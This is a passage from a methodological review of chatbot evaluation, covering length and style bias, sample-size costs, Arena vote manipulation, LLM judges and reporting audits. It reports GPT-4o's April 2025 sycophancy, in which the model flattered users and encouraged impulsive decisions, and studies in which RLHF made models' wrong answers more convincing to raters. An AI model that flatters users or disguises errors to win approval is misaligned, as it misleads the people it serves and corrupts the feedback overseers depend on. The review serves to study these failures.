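One company has described a similar failure in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had three kinds of evidence about its behaviour before the release:

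- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. None of those required for a release specifically measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. These tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

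OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions were enough to stop the release despite good numbers. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the test included the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but that approval was misleading evidence.

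OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

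These are the company's own accounts, and they contain no win rates or sample sizes. OpenAI also describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, because it had changed several things at once. The accounts are most informative about the decision, in which OpenAI gave a favourable number more weight than a correct but vague impression.

### Comparing answers at equal length

The most common countermeasure is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) does this for a test judged by a language model. It fits a model that predicts the judge's choices from length and other features, then sets the difference in length to zero. This raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena votes also favour long answers, though, so the closer match does not show that the corrected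 scores are free of length bias.

The correction can also remove real quality. Suppose B wins 60% of comparisons, and the regression attributes half of its lead in log-odds to length. At equal length, B's predicted win rate would be about 55%. That is the better figure if B's answers were longer because they were repetitive, but if they were longer because they included a warning that users needed, the correction removed part of B's quality. LMSYS acknowledges this limitation, noting that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Arena likewise notes that positive tone may go together with quality.

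Correcting for length is harder in a small study. If nearly all of one model's answers are twice as long as the other's, there are few pairs of similar length from which to estimate an equal-length win rate, and the result depends mostly on the formula assumed for the effect of length. Chatbot Arena has many models and a large number of votes, so it often compares short and long answers from different models. In a study of two models, researchers can instead ask both for answers of about 150 words. This removes most of the difference in length, but it tests the models under a restriction that ordinary users don't impose.

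Adjusting for length also leaves other biases in place. A short answer can still flatter the user, and once researchers adjust for length, developers may gain more from features they haven't adjusted for.

### Checking answers, helping raters and waiting

Researchers can measure approval and correctness separately by using questions with checkable answers, as Wen and colleagues did. If raters accept 40% of the old model's wrong answers and 60% of the new one's, part of the new model's advantage in ratings comes from more convincing mistakes. To test for sycophancy, researchers also need to include a user who states or defends a wrong answer, as Naveed and Fain did. But most open-domain dialogue has no correct answer, and a chatbot that is reliable about facts may still flatter people who ask for advice about a quarrel.

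More time or better tools can help raters find mistakes, but the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study misjudged 45.7% of the trained model's programs even though they had ten minutes and could run the code. Wen and colleagues list other forms of help, such as having a language model criticise an answer or debate it with another model, but note that most research on these methods has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

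A cheaper idea is to ask raters about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. *Style Over Substance* found that this significantly improved evaluations by language models, particularly of factual accuracy, but not evaluations by crowdworkers. This makes sense if people's main difficulty is not knowing which facts are wrong, since a separate question about accuracy doesn't tell them.

Researchers can also measure what happens after the conversation. In the email study, the personas received different ratings, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. Ratings taken right after a conversation miss slower effects. In other experiments, the study in which most people chose the sycophantic AI found that such AI made talking to other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

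*RLHS* (2025) applies the same idea to training by simulating what happens after an answer, so that feedback can take the consequences into account. This avoids a long wait, but the feedback is only as good as the simulation. Real outcomes take longer to collect, participants drop out, and whether someone's week went well depends on much besides a chatbot. Long-term satisfaction may also be biased, because people can remain satisfied with a chatbot that never tells them they are wrong.

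### When style is part of what users value

All these corrections assume that researchers can tell a bias from a legitimate preference. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the RLHF textbook, Lambert argues that style is inseparable from the information it conveys and is a large part of what makes text valuable. Even if RLHF only made models more fun to use, Lambert would count that as a real benefit. Lambert attributes the success of Meta's Llama 3 in Chatbot Arena to answers that were more succinct and clever than those of its contemporaries, which would mean that people do not simply reward length. Starling Beta rose ten places after preference training that made its answers longer in a way that helped raters.

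Lambert also accepts that many developers went too far and produced long-winded models that scored well on chat tests but were not robust in general use. The disagreement is therefore about which features of style are useful, and in what amount. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a user who rates an assistant as disrespectful is reporting a real defect, so researchers who treat every effect of style as bias replace users' preferences with their own.

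Observed votes cannot show whether polish helps raters or hides mistakes, because style and content vary together in ordinary answers. LMSYS proposed randomised trials for this reason. Researchers could write each answer in a plain and a polished version with the same facts, put an error into half of the answers, and randomly assign raters to versions. If polish makes correct answers easier to understand and raters find the errors equally often in both versions, style is a benefit. If raters miss more errors in the polished version, polish is hiding mistakes. Researchers could then point out the errors and ask the raters to choose again. If a preference disappears, it was probably a mistake about quality, but if it remains, it more likely reflects something the raters value.

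Sycophancy needs a similar experiment that varies warmth and agreement separately. Naveed and Fain told their objective persona to be respectful, but it also disagreed more and gave less validation than the others, so we can't tell from its low ratings whether people disliked the disagreement or the lack of validation. If users like a warm correction as much as warm agreement, developers can remove false agreement without losing approval. If they still prefer the agreement, making the model more accurate will lower its approval.

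In these experiments a larger sample does help, because the researchers assign the style at random and keep the content the same.

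## What more human judgements cost, and what is used instead

Researchers can benefit from a larger sample only if they can afford to collect it. Smith and colleagues reported how long their crowdworkers took, which can be used to estimate roughly how much it costs to compare two chatbots reliably.

### The cost in worker-hours

In the pairwise per-turn format, Smith and colleagues kept an average of 231 turn ratings for each pair of models and each question, from 5.73 hours of work. A typical conversation had six ratings, so workers completed about 6.7 conversations an hour. At that rate, collecting the 785 independent conversations needed to detect a true win rate of 55% with 80% power would take about 117 hours. Ten models make 45 pairs, so testing each pair separately would take about 5,260 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

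| True win rate | Conversations per pair | Worker-hours, one pair | Worker-hours, 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 29 | 1,310 |
| 55% | 785 | 117 | 5,260 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 729 | 32,800 |

These hours cover only one question, such as which chatbot people prefer. Smith and colleagues also allowed each worker only one conversation per pair and question, so 785 conversations would require 785 workers. Researchers need fewer conversations if they use ratings from every turn instead of one result per conversation. For example, 327 six-turn conversations, or about 49 hours, are enough if ratings within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3.

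Judging finished conversations is faster. Smith and colleagues' readers produced an average of 324 ratings in 6.03 hours, so 785 ratings would take about 15 hours. However, researchers must first collect the conversations. When people rate one model at a time, the amount of work grows with the number of models rather than the number of pairs. But these ratings drift from day to day, so the old models need new ratings whenever researchers add another model. Pairwise tests also need new judgements of the baseline, because nobody has compared it with the new model.

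Longer conversations and expert raters raise the cost further. Conversations in the ABC-Eval study had about 30 turns, compared with 12 here (six on each side), so a conversation of that length would take two and a half times as long at the same pace. Experts agree with each other more than crowdworkers do but are harder to recruit. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, notes that extending an expert study to newer models becomes less and less feasible as the organisers lose access to the experts. A new group of experts would also give somewhat different scores.

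Developers may replace a model before researchers finish studying it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes a week in November 2024 when the top place on Chatbot Arena passed from a Google model to an OpenAI model and then to a newer Google model.

### Sharing votes between pairs

The Bradley-Terry model lets researchers compare the chatbots without testing all 45 pairs. It gives each chatbot one score, so it can also use indirect evidence. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each win rate corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model multiplies the two odds to get 2.25 to 1. It therefore predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

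To see how much this saves, suppose K models are about equally good and raters compare every pair m times. Any two models have m direct votes between them. Each of the other K − 2 models adds an indirect comparison worth m/2 votes, because it combines two results that both contain sampling error. The total is

m + (K − 2)m/2 = Km/2.

With ten models, the estimate for each pair is as precise as 5m direct votes would make it. A study would so need 157 conversations per pair instead of 785, which reduces the total from 5,260 hours to about 1,050.

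This saving depends on assumptions that Singh and colleagues list. The sampled comparisons must be unbiased, a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other, and preferences must not form a cycle. If preferences do form a cycle, the indirect votes can support the wrong winner.

### Public arenas

Public arenas replace paid raters with volunteers, who get free access to chatbots. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and had collected 2,011,939 votes by October 6, 2024 (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the chatbots by the resulting scores. Lee takes 500 votes or fewer as typical for one pair of chatbots. That is too few to reliably detect a 55% win rate from those votes alone, so the ranking of similar chatbots relies heavily on votes that compare each of them with other chatbots.

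The voters decide whether to take part and what to ask, so they may not resemble the people who will use a chatbot. They also have no strong reason to vote carefully. To test how much careless votes matter, Zhao and colleagues replaced some of 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. When they replaced 10%, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third kept its rank.

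Random votes pull all win rates towards 50% in the same proportion, so with enough votes they should leave the order mostly unchanged. The shifts probably arose because many models had similar scores and the average model had only about 1,700 votes. More votes would reduce these shifts, but not the effect of deliberately manipulating a fixed share of the votes. When Zhao and colleagues turned 10% of the votes into votes for a chosen model, each of the three models they tried this with rose by at least four places.

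Someone who wants to cheat has to recognise the chosen model's anonymous answers. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that does this by checking how probable each word would be if the model had written it. For Llama 2 7B, the program identified 91% of the model's answers and correctly rejected 88% of the others. They also got past the site's bot detection and submitted 100 automated votes, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

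Removing voters who disagree with the majority on a question would not reliably separate careless voters from careful ones, because careful voters can disagree too. Four computer science students who had clear instructions and unlimited time rated answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organisation. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of the models, since people tend to agree more about these.

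### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues raised a different problem. They analysed records of 2 million votes and found that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such versions on the site, Google had ten and academic laboratories had none. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

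To see what a developer could gain, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. With a 17-point gap, the higher-scoring copy would be expected to beat the other about 52% of the time. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so two scores for the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not surprising. A difference of a few places on the leaderboard can therefore be due to luck.

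The more versions a developer tests, the more luck can raise its best score. If all the versions are equally good, the best score will on average exceed the true one by about 1.5 standard errors with ten versions and 2 with 27. The standard error here is about 11 points, so luck would add roughly 17 or 22 points. Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but they give two different figures. They report about 100 points for ten versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. Gains that large require versions that really differ in how much voters like them.

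LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point claim and states that the numbers behind it are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. It also disputes the share of open models, giving 40.9% instead of the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. Most of that difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models with only their weights published received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

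LMArena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that developers can still try dozens of versions and keep the one with the highest score. If LMArena counts only votes cast after the developer has chosen, luck in the earlier votes won't inflate the published score. But the developer will still have picked the version that Arena voters like best, which may not be the best version for other users.

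Access to Arena data can help developers in a similar way. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena examples in their models' training mixture from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. They estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

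The dispute has continued into 2026. The site, now called Arena, still had its reply posted in August. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues' findings to argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than performance on long and consequential tasks. That may be true, but those findings are mainly about unequal testing and access to data.

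### Signals from deployed chatbots

A company with a released chatbot can also learn from how people use it. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot gave to the public. They counted an answer from the user, a long answer, or a positive reaction as a signal that the reply was good. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation so far and the chatbot's reply. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies and sent the one that the classifier scored highest.

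Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with those of the original chatbot. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and two undesirable properties that a language model identified in the replies.

| Signal for choosing replies | Wins minus losses | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
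| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting replies that users were likely to answer did not make the chatbot better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked people into responding. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a sample of 200 replies per method. At that size, the rise from 17.0% to 24.5% could be chance, though the fall to 8.5% is less likely to be.

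Pang and colleagues used the signals to improve a chatbot, but their results also apply to evaluation. A company that ranked its chatbots by how often users reply could end up choosing the one that starts the most arguments. Selecting for joy could favour a chatbot that avoids all controversy, and such a chatbot may also avoid serious subjects that users want to discuss.

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions during the same period and compares what they do. Comparing last month's users with this month's would be misleading, because the users may have changed. Behaviour usually differs only slightly between versions, so these tests need many users. To have 80% power to detect an increase from 40% to 41% in the share of users who return the next day, a company needs about 38,000 users per version. A company with a popular chatbot can easily reach that number, but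 most university laboratories cannot.

Other researchers usually cannot repeat an A/B test, and Smith and colleagues note that what users want may not match the goals of the research. Even a very large test can measure the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI's A/B tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update looked good because users liked a version that flattered them.

### Simulated users

Researchers without access to real users can have a language model play one. They give it a personality and a goal, such as planning a cheap holiday, and have it talk to each chatbot. People or another language model then judge the conversations. This can save most of the labour. Smith and colleagues found that workers took about nine minutes to hold a conversation while choosing between replies, but readers took just over a minute to compare two finished conversations.

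However, a thousand conversations with one simulated user do not represent a thousand people. Giving the simulated user different personalities adds some variety, but the same language model writes all its messages and may give each personality the same habits. For example, if the simulated user always explains its problem clearly, the test won't show which chatbot copes better with vague requests. If it never objects to repetition, a repetitive chatbot won't score lower for repeating itself.

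A chatbot's rank can depend on who plays the user. In the ACUTE-Eval study, one model beat a baseline when the two were compared on conversations with people, but lost to it in self-chat, where each model talks to itself. Separate simulated users avoid some of the problems of self-chat, but researchers still have to check them against people.

A simulated user can be less realistic when the test is narrow. In Naveed and Fain's study of sycophancy, the simulated user only had to keep arguing for a wrong answer.

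Researchers who want to use simulated users more broadly can give people the same goals and have them hold some of the conversations. They can then check whether both kinds of user favour the same chatbot, and by how much. Having people rate the simulated conversations isn't enough, because this tests the rating rather than the simulated user's behaviour.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge replaces the rater instead of the user. Researchers give a language model the prompt or conversation, one or more answers and instructions for judging them, and it returns a verdict. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), this approach is appealing because it handles meaning better than word-overlap scores and costs less than human annotation. Developers now also use these verdicts to train models and filter data.

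*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on tasks in which a model calls software tools, used 321,648 pairs of judge calls. People working at the pace of Smith and colleagues' readers would need about 6,000 hours to make that many judgements.

LLM judges tend to match people better on average than on individual items. Pang and colleagues found low agreement between GPT-3.5 and experts on which of two replies was better, although the model's overall results roughly followed the crowdworkers'. Ranking chatbots requires only that the averages be right, but averaging doesn't remove the systematic errors that LLM judges make alongside random ones.

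*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists three known biases of LLM judges, which may favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers from the same model as the judge. Researchers can reduce position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. A preference for the judge's own answers matters less if both chatbots come from the same base model, as in the tests of CausalRM, where a Qwen model judged two other Qwen models.

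*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that corrections can turn moderate differences in quality into ties and so hide a real improvement.

Current LLM judges still need checking against human ratings. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 texts themselves to improve the judge's instructions and another 108 to test it. They compared judges including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and chose Kimi K3 because it offered the best balance of agreement and cost. Its agreement with people on fluency was 0.55, measured by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises small disagreements less than large ones. It also scored texts half a point lower than people did on average, and the gap varied between languages. If a judge is equally strict with two chatbots, its strictness doesn't affect a comparison between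 them, but strictness that varies by language can distort a comparison between languages.

Other judges are too lenient. *The RAT* (2026) tested judges on systems that look up documents before answering. The judges accepted most of the successful results but also many failures, so they overestimated how well the systems worked.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad answers that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate is then tp + f(1 − p), so

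p = (acceptance rate − f)/(t − f).

If a judge accepts 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones and 66% of all answers, the true success rate is 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses error rates like these in a more general statistical method, in which the rates can differ between kinds of output.

The error rates may also differ between chatbots. Suppose RLHF has made a chatbot's wrong answers more convincing, so the judge accepts 45% of them instead of 30%. An acceptance rate of 66% would then mean that only 47% of its answers are good, but researchers who used the old error rate would still report 60%.

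### Why more judges add little

Asking several language models does not help much if they make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li and colleagues gave 32 language models three sets of language inference tasks that many people had already answered. In these tasks, the judge decides, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

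By the design-effect formula, 32 judges are worth about two independent votes when the average correlation between their errors is about 0.48, since 32/(1 + 31 × 0.48) is about 2. At that correlation, a hundred judges would still be worth only about two votes.

Li and colleagues also measured how closely the panel's answers matched the whole distribution of human answers. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% choose another, an ideal panel would split the same way. Depending on the task, 32 judges matched the human distribution about as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people. The researchers estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would not raise these figures above 2.4 to 4.0.

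In small panels of five or seven judges, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but more distinctive ones increased the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

These tasks have a fixed set of answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to dialogue. But the shared errors probably aren't limited to language inference, since *AgentJudgeBench* also found that its six judges failed in similar ways on difficult items. Agreement between judges can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

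### Combining a judge with human labels

People can correct an LLM judge without judging everything themselves. Let j be 1 if the judge prefers model B and 0 if it prefers model A, and let h be the human verdict on the same item. The judge rates a large sample of N items, and both the judge and people rate a smaller sample of n items. The combined estimate of B's win rate is

(mean of j over the N items) + (mean of h − j over the n items).

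The second term corrects for the judge's estimated bias. Suppose the judge picks B on 64% of 10,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts, the judge picks B 62% of the time and people pick B 55% of the time. The correction is −7 points, so the combined estimate is 57%.

This method is a form of prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's predictions to supplement a smaller set of real measurements. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) analyses how much human work it can save. The estimate is unbiased if both samples are drawn at random from the same items, even if the judge is biased. But the correction comes from only n items, so its sampling error remains however many items the judge rates.

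If the judge and people agree 80% of the time in the example, the combined estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6.2 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 6.9 points, so the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts improve the precision only slightly.

Researchers can do better by giving the judge less weight:

(mean of h over the n items) + λ × (mean of j over the N items − mean of j over the n items).

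With λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. When N is very large, the variance is

[Var(h) − 2λCov(h, j) + λ²Var(j)]/n.

The best weight is λ = Cov(h, j)/Var(j), which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)Var(h)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the human verdicts h and the judge's verdicts j. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed for the same variance by a fraction ρ².

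Suppose people and the judge each choose B half the time and agree on 80% of items. They both choose B on 40% of items, so the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15. Each set of verdicts has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. At the best weight, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 0.6², or 36%.

| Agreement with people | Correlation | Human labels needed, full weight | Human labels needed, best weight | Saving at the best weight |
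|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 785 | 785 | – |
| 70% | 0.4 | 942 | 659 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 628 | 502 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 314 | 283 | 64% |

A judge with 70% agreement makes the estimate less precise at full weight but slightly more precise at the best weight. The savings in the table are maximums because they assume an unlimited supply of items for the judge. If the judge rates only as many extra items as people do, the saving at 80% agreement falls from 36% to 18%. Extra items are easy to produce when a chatbot answers written prompts, but someone has to hold each live conversation with the chatbot before the judge can rate it.

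Disagreement between people also limits how many labels a judge can save. If two people agree on a share a of items and choose each model half the time, their verdicts have a correlation of 2a − 1. This is the share of the variation in a single person's verdicts that comes from the items. Without information about the person, a judge can't predict the rest. OpenAI's labelers agreed about 73% of the time. At that rate, a perfect judge could save at most 2 × 0.73 − 1, or 46%, of the labels. People may agree less often about two very similar chatbots, which would lower the limit.

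### Judging models that are better than the judge

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save when the new model may be more capable than the judge. The limit applies to tasks with verdicts such as correct or incorrect. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. They also prove that no other unbiased method that treats the verdicts as simple random samples can do better than the weighted estimate.

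A judge can reach high agreement with the truth without finding many mistakes, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that it will save labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer has 90% agreement but saves no labels, since its verdicts never vary. A judge that rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones also has 90% agreement, but it would save about 44% of the labels.

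Without human labels, a judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 10 more. The judge agrees with A on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, but with B on only 90, so it ranks A higher even though B answered more questions correctly.

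The 50% limit doesn't directly apply to two closely matched chatbots. Each wins about half of its comparisons, so a judge that agrees with humans 80% of the time falls outside the theorem's conditions. The fraction of human judgements saved is still ρ², and when verdicts are evenly split, it exceeds half only if agreement is above about 85%. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge six models on MT-Bench, the possible saving was below half for every model. Larger savings are possible for weak models, or where judging an answer is much easier than producing one.

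In *The RAT*, researchers added many verdicts from an automatic judge to 200 human-labelled samples, but the judge's false positive rate was too high for its verdicts to replace even a modest amount of human labelling. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues point out that people are also needed to check the judge. Their labels can be expensive when the task requires experts, as with clinical texts.

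The same arithmetic applies when crowdworkers are used in place of experts. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. If verdicts are split evenly between the two options, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.26, so even an unlimited number of crowdworker votes would reduce the number of labels needed from researchers by only about 7%.

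## How such studies are reported, and what a sound report contains

Readers can check a published win rate only if the paper gives the necessary numbers. To calculate a design effect, for example, they need to know how many judgements each rater made. Two audits from 2026 found that natural language processing papers often leave out this kind of information.

### What papers report

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long or open-ended generated text. The papers came from EMNLP and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional chapters. Dialogue was the most common task, with 40 papers.

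The researchers checked each paper for 20 details of its human evaluation. Not every detail applies to every study, so they expected a typical paper to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13. The table shows, for some of these details, how many papers reported each one.

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
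| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median sample was 170 items. Among papers that stated the number of raters, three was the most common (32%), followed by two (20%). If raters make one independent choice between two chatbots for each of 170 items, a study has 80% power to detect only win rates of about 61% or more. With only three raters, personal tastes add further uncertainty that rating more items cannot remove.

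These percentages probably understate the gaps, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information about a detail, even if inadequate. But they looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper, so they would have missed a better description of a later one. Their three junior readers also made mistakes, matching the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time in a check that covered only five papers.

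An earlier audit also found poor reporting. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) compared 66 papers on generated text with 29 recommended evaluation practices and found that papers followed them 27% of the time on average. The median in the newer audit is seven of 20 details, or 35%, but the two lists differ too much for the higher figure to show an improvement.

### Changes since 2018

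Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. An annotation task here is any job in which people label or judge the same data under the same instructions, so the audit covers both dataset creation and model evaluation. Each task's score is the share of applicable details that the paper reports.

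Papers usually described how researchers recruited the annotators (90.4% of tasks), how expert the annotators were (86.5%) and how many items they annotated (86.0%). Papers mentioned the annotators' training (18.7%) or language proficiency (24.0%) much less often, and only 34.1% made the guidelines available.

Average scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after that. Throughout the period, studies that evaluated models reported less than studies that created datasets, and more often omitted details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control. These omissions matter because readers of an evaluation often see only the average result, while users of a published dataset can at least inspect its labels.

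Gemini's labels matched the researchers' final labels on 79.9% of details, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (79.2%). But this check used only 41 papers, and only about four of them were on open-ended generation, compared with 44% of the papers in the main audit, so Gemini's accuracy on papers about chatbots is uncertain.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". Papers that mention annotation so prominently probably describe it better than most. This may partly explain why recruitment looks well reported in their audit, while 65% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read gave no information about the recruitment platform. The two audits also define recruitment differently. A paper that says only that its raters were students describes a recruitment strategy but not a platform.

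Both audits cover only publications linked to the ACL, so they leave out company reports and general machine learning conferences, such as the one that published the COALA and CausalRM studies. They also measure only what papers report, and researchers may have trained their raters carefully without mentioning it.

By Mei and colleagues' counts, 61% of papers on long-form generation used human evaluation in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number that used it still nearly doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but the total number of papers on long-form generation grew faster. Long-form generation papers with human evaluation stayed at around 20% of all papers at the conferences. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the papers and made some errors.

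Some studies now collect human ratings mainly to check LLM judges. Errors in these ratings can make a judge look better or worse than it is, but Mei and colleagues did not find obviously better reporting in these studies.

### What an agreement figure means

Inter-annotator agreement is one of the few signs of reliability that papers often report, but it is easy to misread. Raw agreement depends on how often raters choose each answer. Suppose two raters each prefer chatbot B in 90% of conversations. Even if their choices were unrelated, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

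κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agree on 85% of conversations, kappa is only 0.17. If each had chosen B half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

Agreement scores that are corrected for chance can also mislead when one answer is very rare. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, very few papers mentioned the annotators' nation of origin. Krippendorff's alpha for that detail was negative, which normally means that people agree less often than they would by chance. The researchers attribute the negative value to how few papers mentioned it, not to real disagreement.

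Mei and colleagues warn that a single agreement figure mixes real differences of opinion with problems such as unclear instructions. Asking raters to judge some conversations twice can help separate the two. Raters who repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time probably have stable but different tastes. If they repeat their own choices only 60% of the time, the question may be unclear or the chatbots too similar to tell apart. Agreement close to chance is not a fault in the study when the two chatbots are equally good.

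Agreement can be artificially high because some researchers keep only the items on which all raters agree. Mei and colleagues list this practice among the quality-control methods they found. Suppose three raters judge each item, and each independently prefers B with a probability of 60%. All three choose B on 21.6% of items and A on 6.4%. If the researchers discard the rest, agreement is perfect and B's win rate is 77%.

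### Repeating published evaluations

Repeating a study is a more direct way to find out whether its result is reliable. Belz, Thomson and others described the difficulties of doing this in a 2023 paper, *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws*. According to Kunilovskaya and colleagues, this and later work showed that many human evaluations cannot be fully reproduced because papers omit essential information about the annotators, materials, instructions and procedures.

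The ReproHum project has asked laboratories to repeat individual experiments with new raters. The organisers first tried to match the original studies in every detail but abandoned this as infeasible. When information about an original study is missing, the laboratories now agree on a reasonable substitute with the organisers.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares eight new repeats with the six original experiments. The last column of the table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the spread between the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. Belz and colleagues consider values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and higher values poor.

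| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Pairs of systems in the original order | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which summaries were most and least informative | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Which paraphrase was closest in meaning | 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats | 4.1 |
| How readable questions and answers were, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
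| Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other | 33.9 |
| Whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

The readability experiment shows why comparing average ratings from different papers is risky. The new raters scored every system 0.57 to 0.94 points lower than the original raters had, but ranked the systems in the same order.

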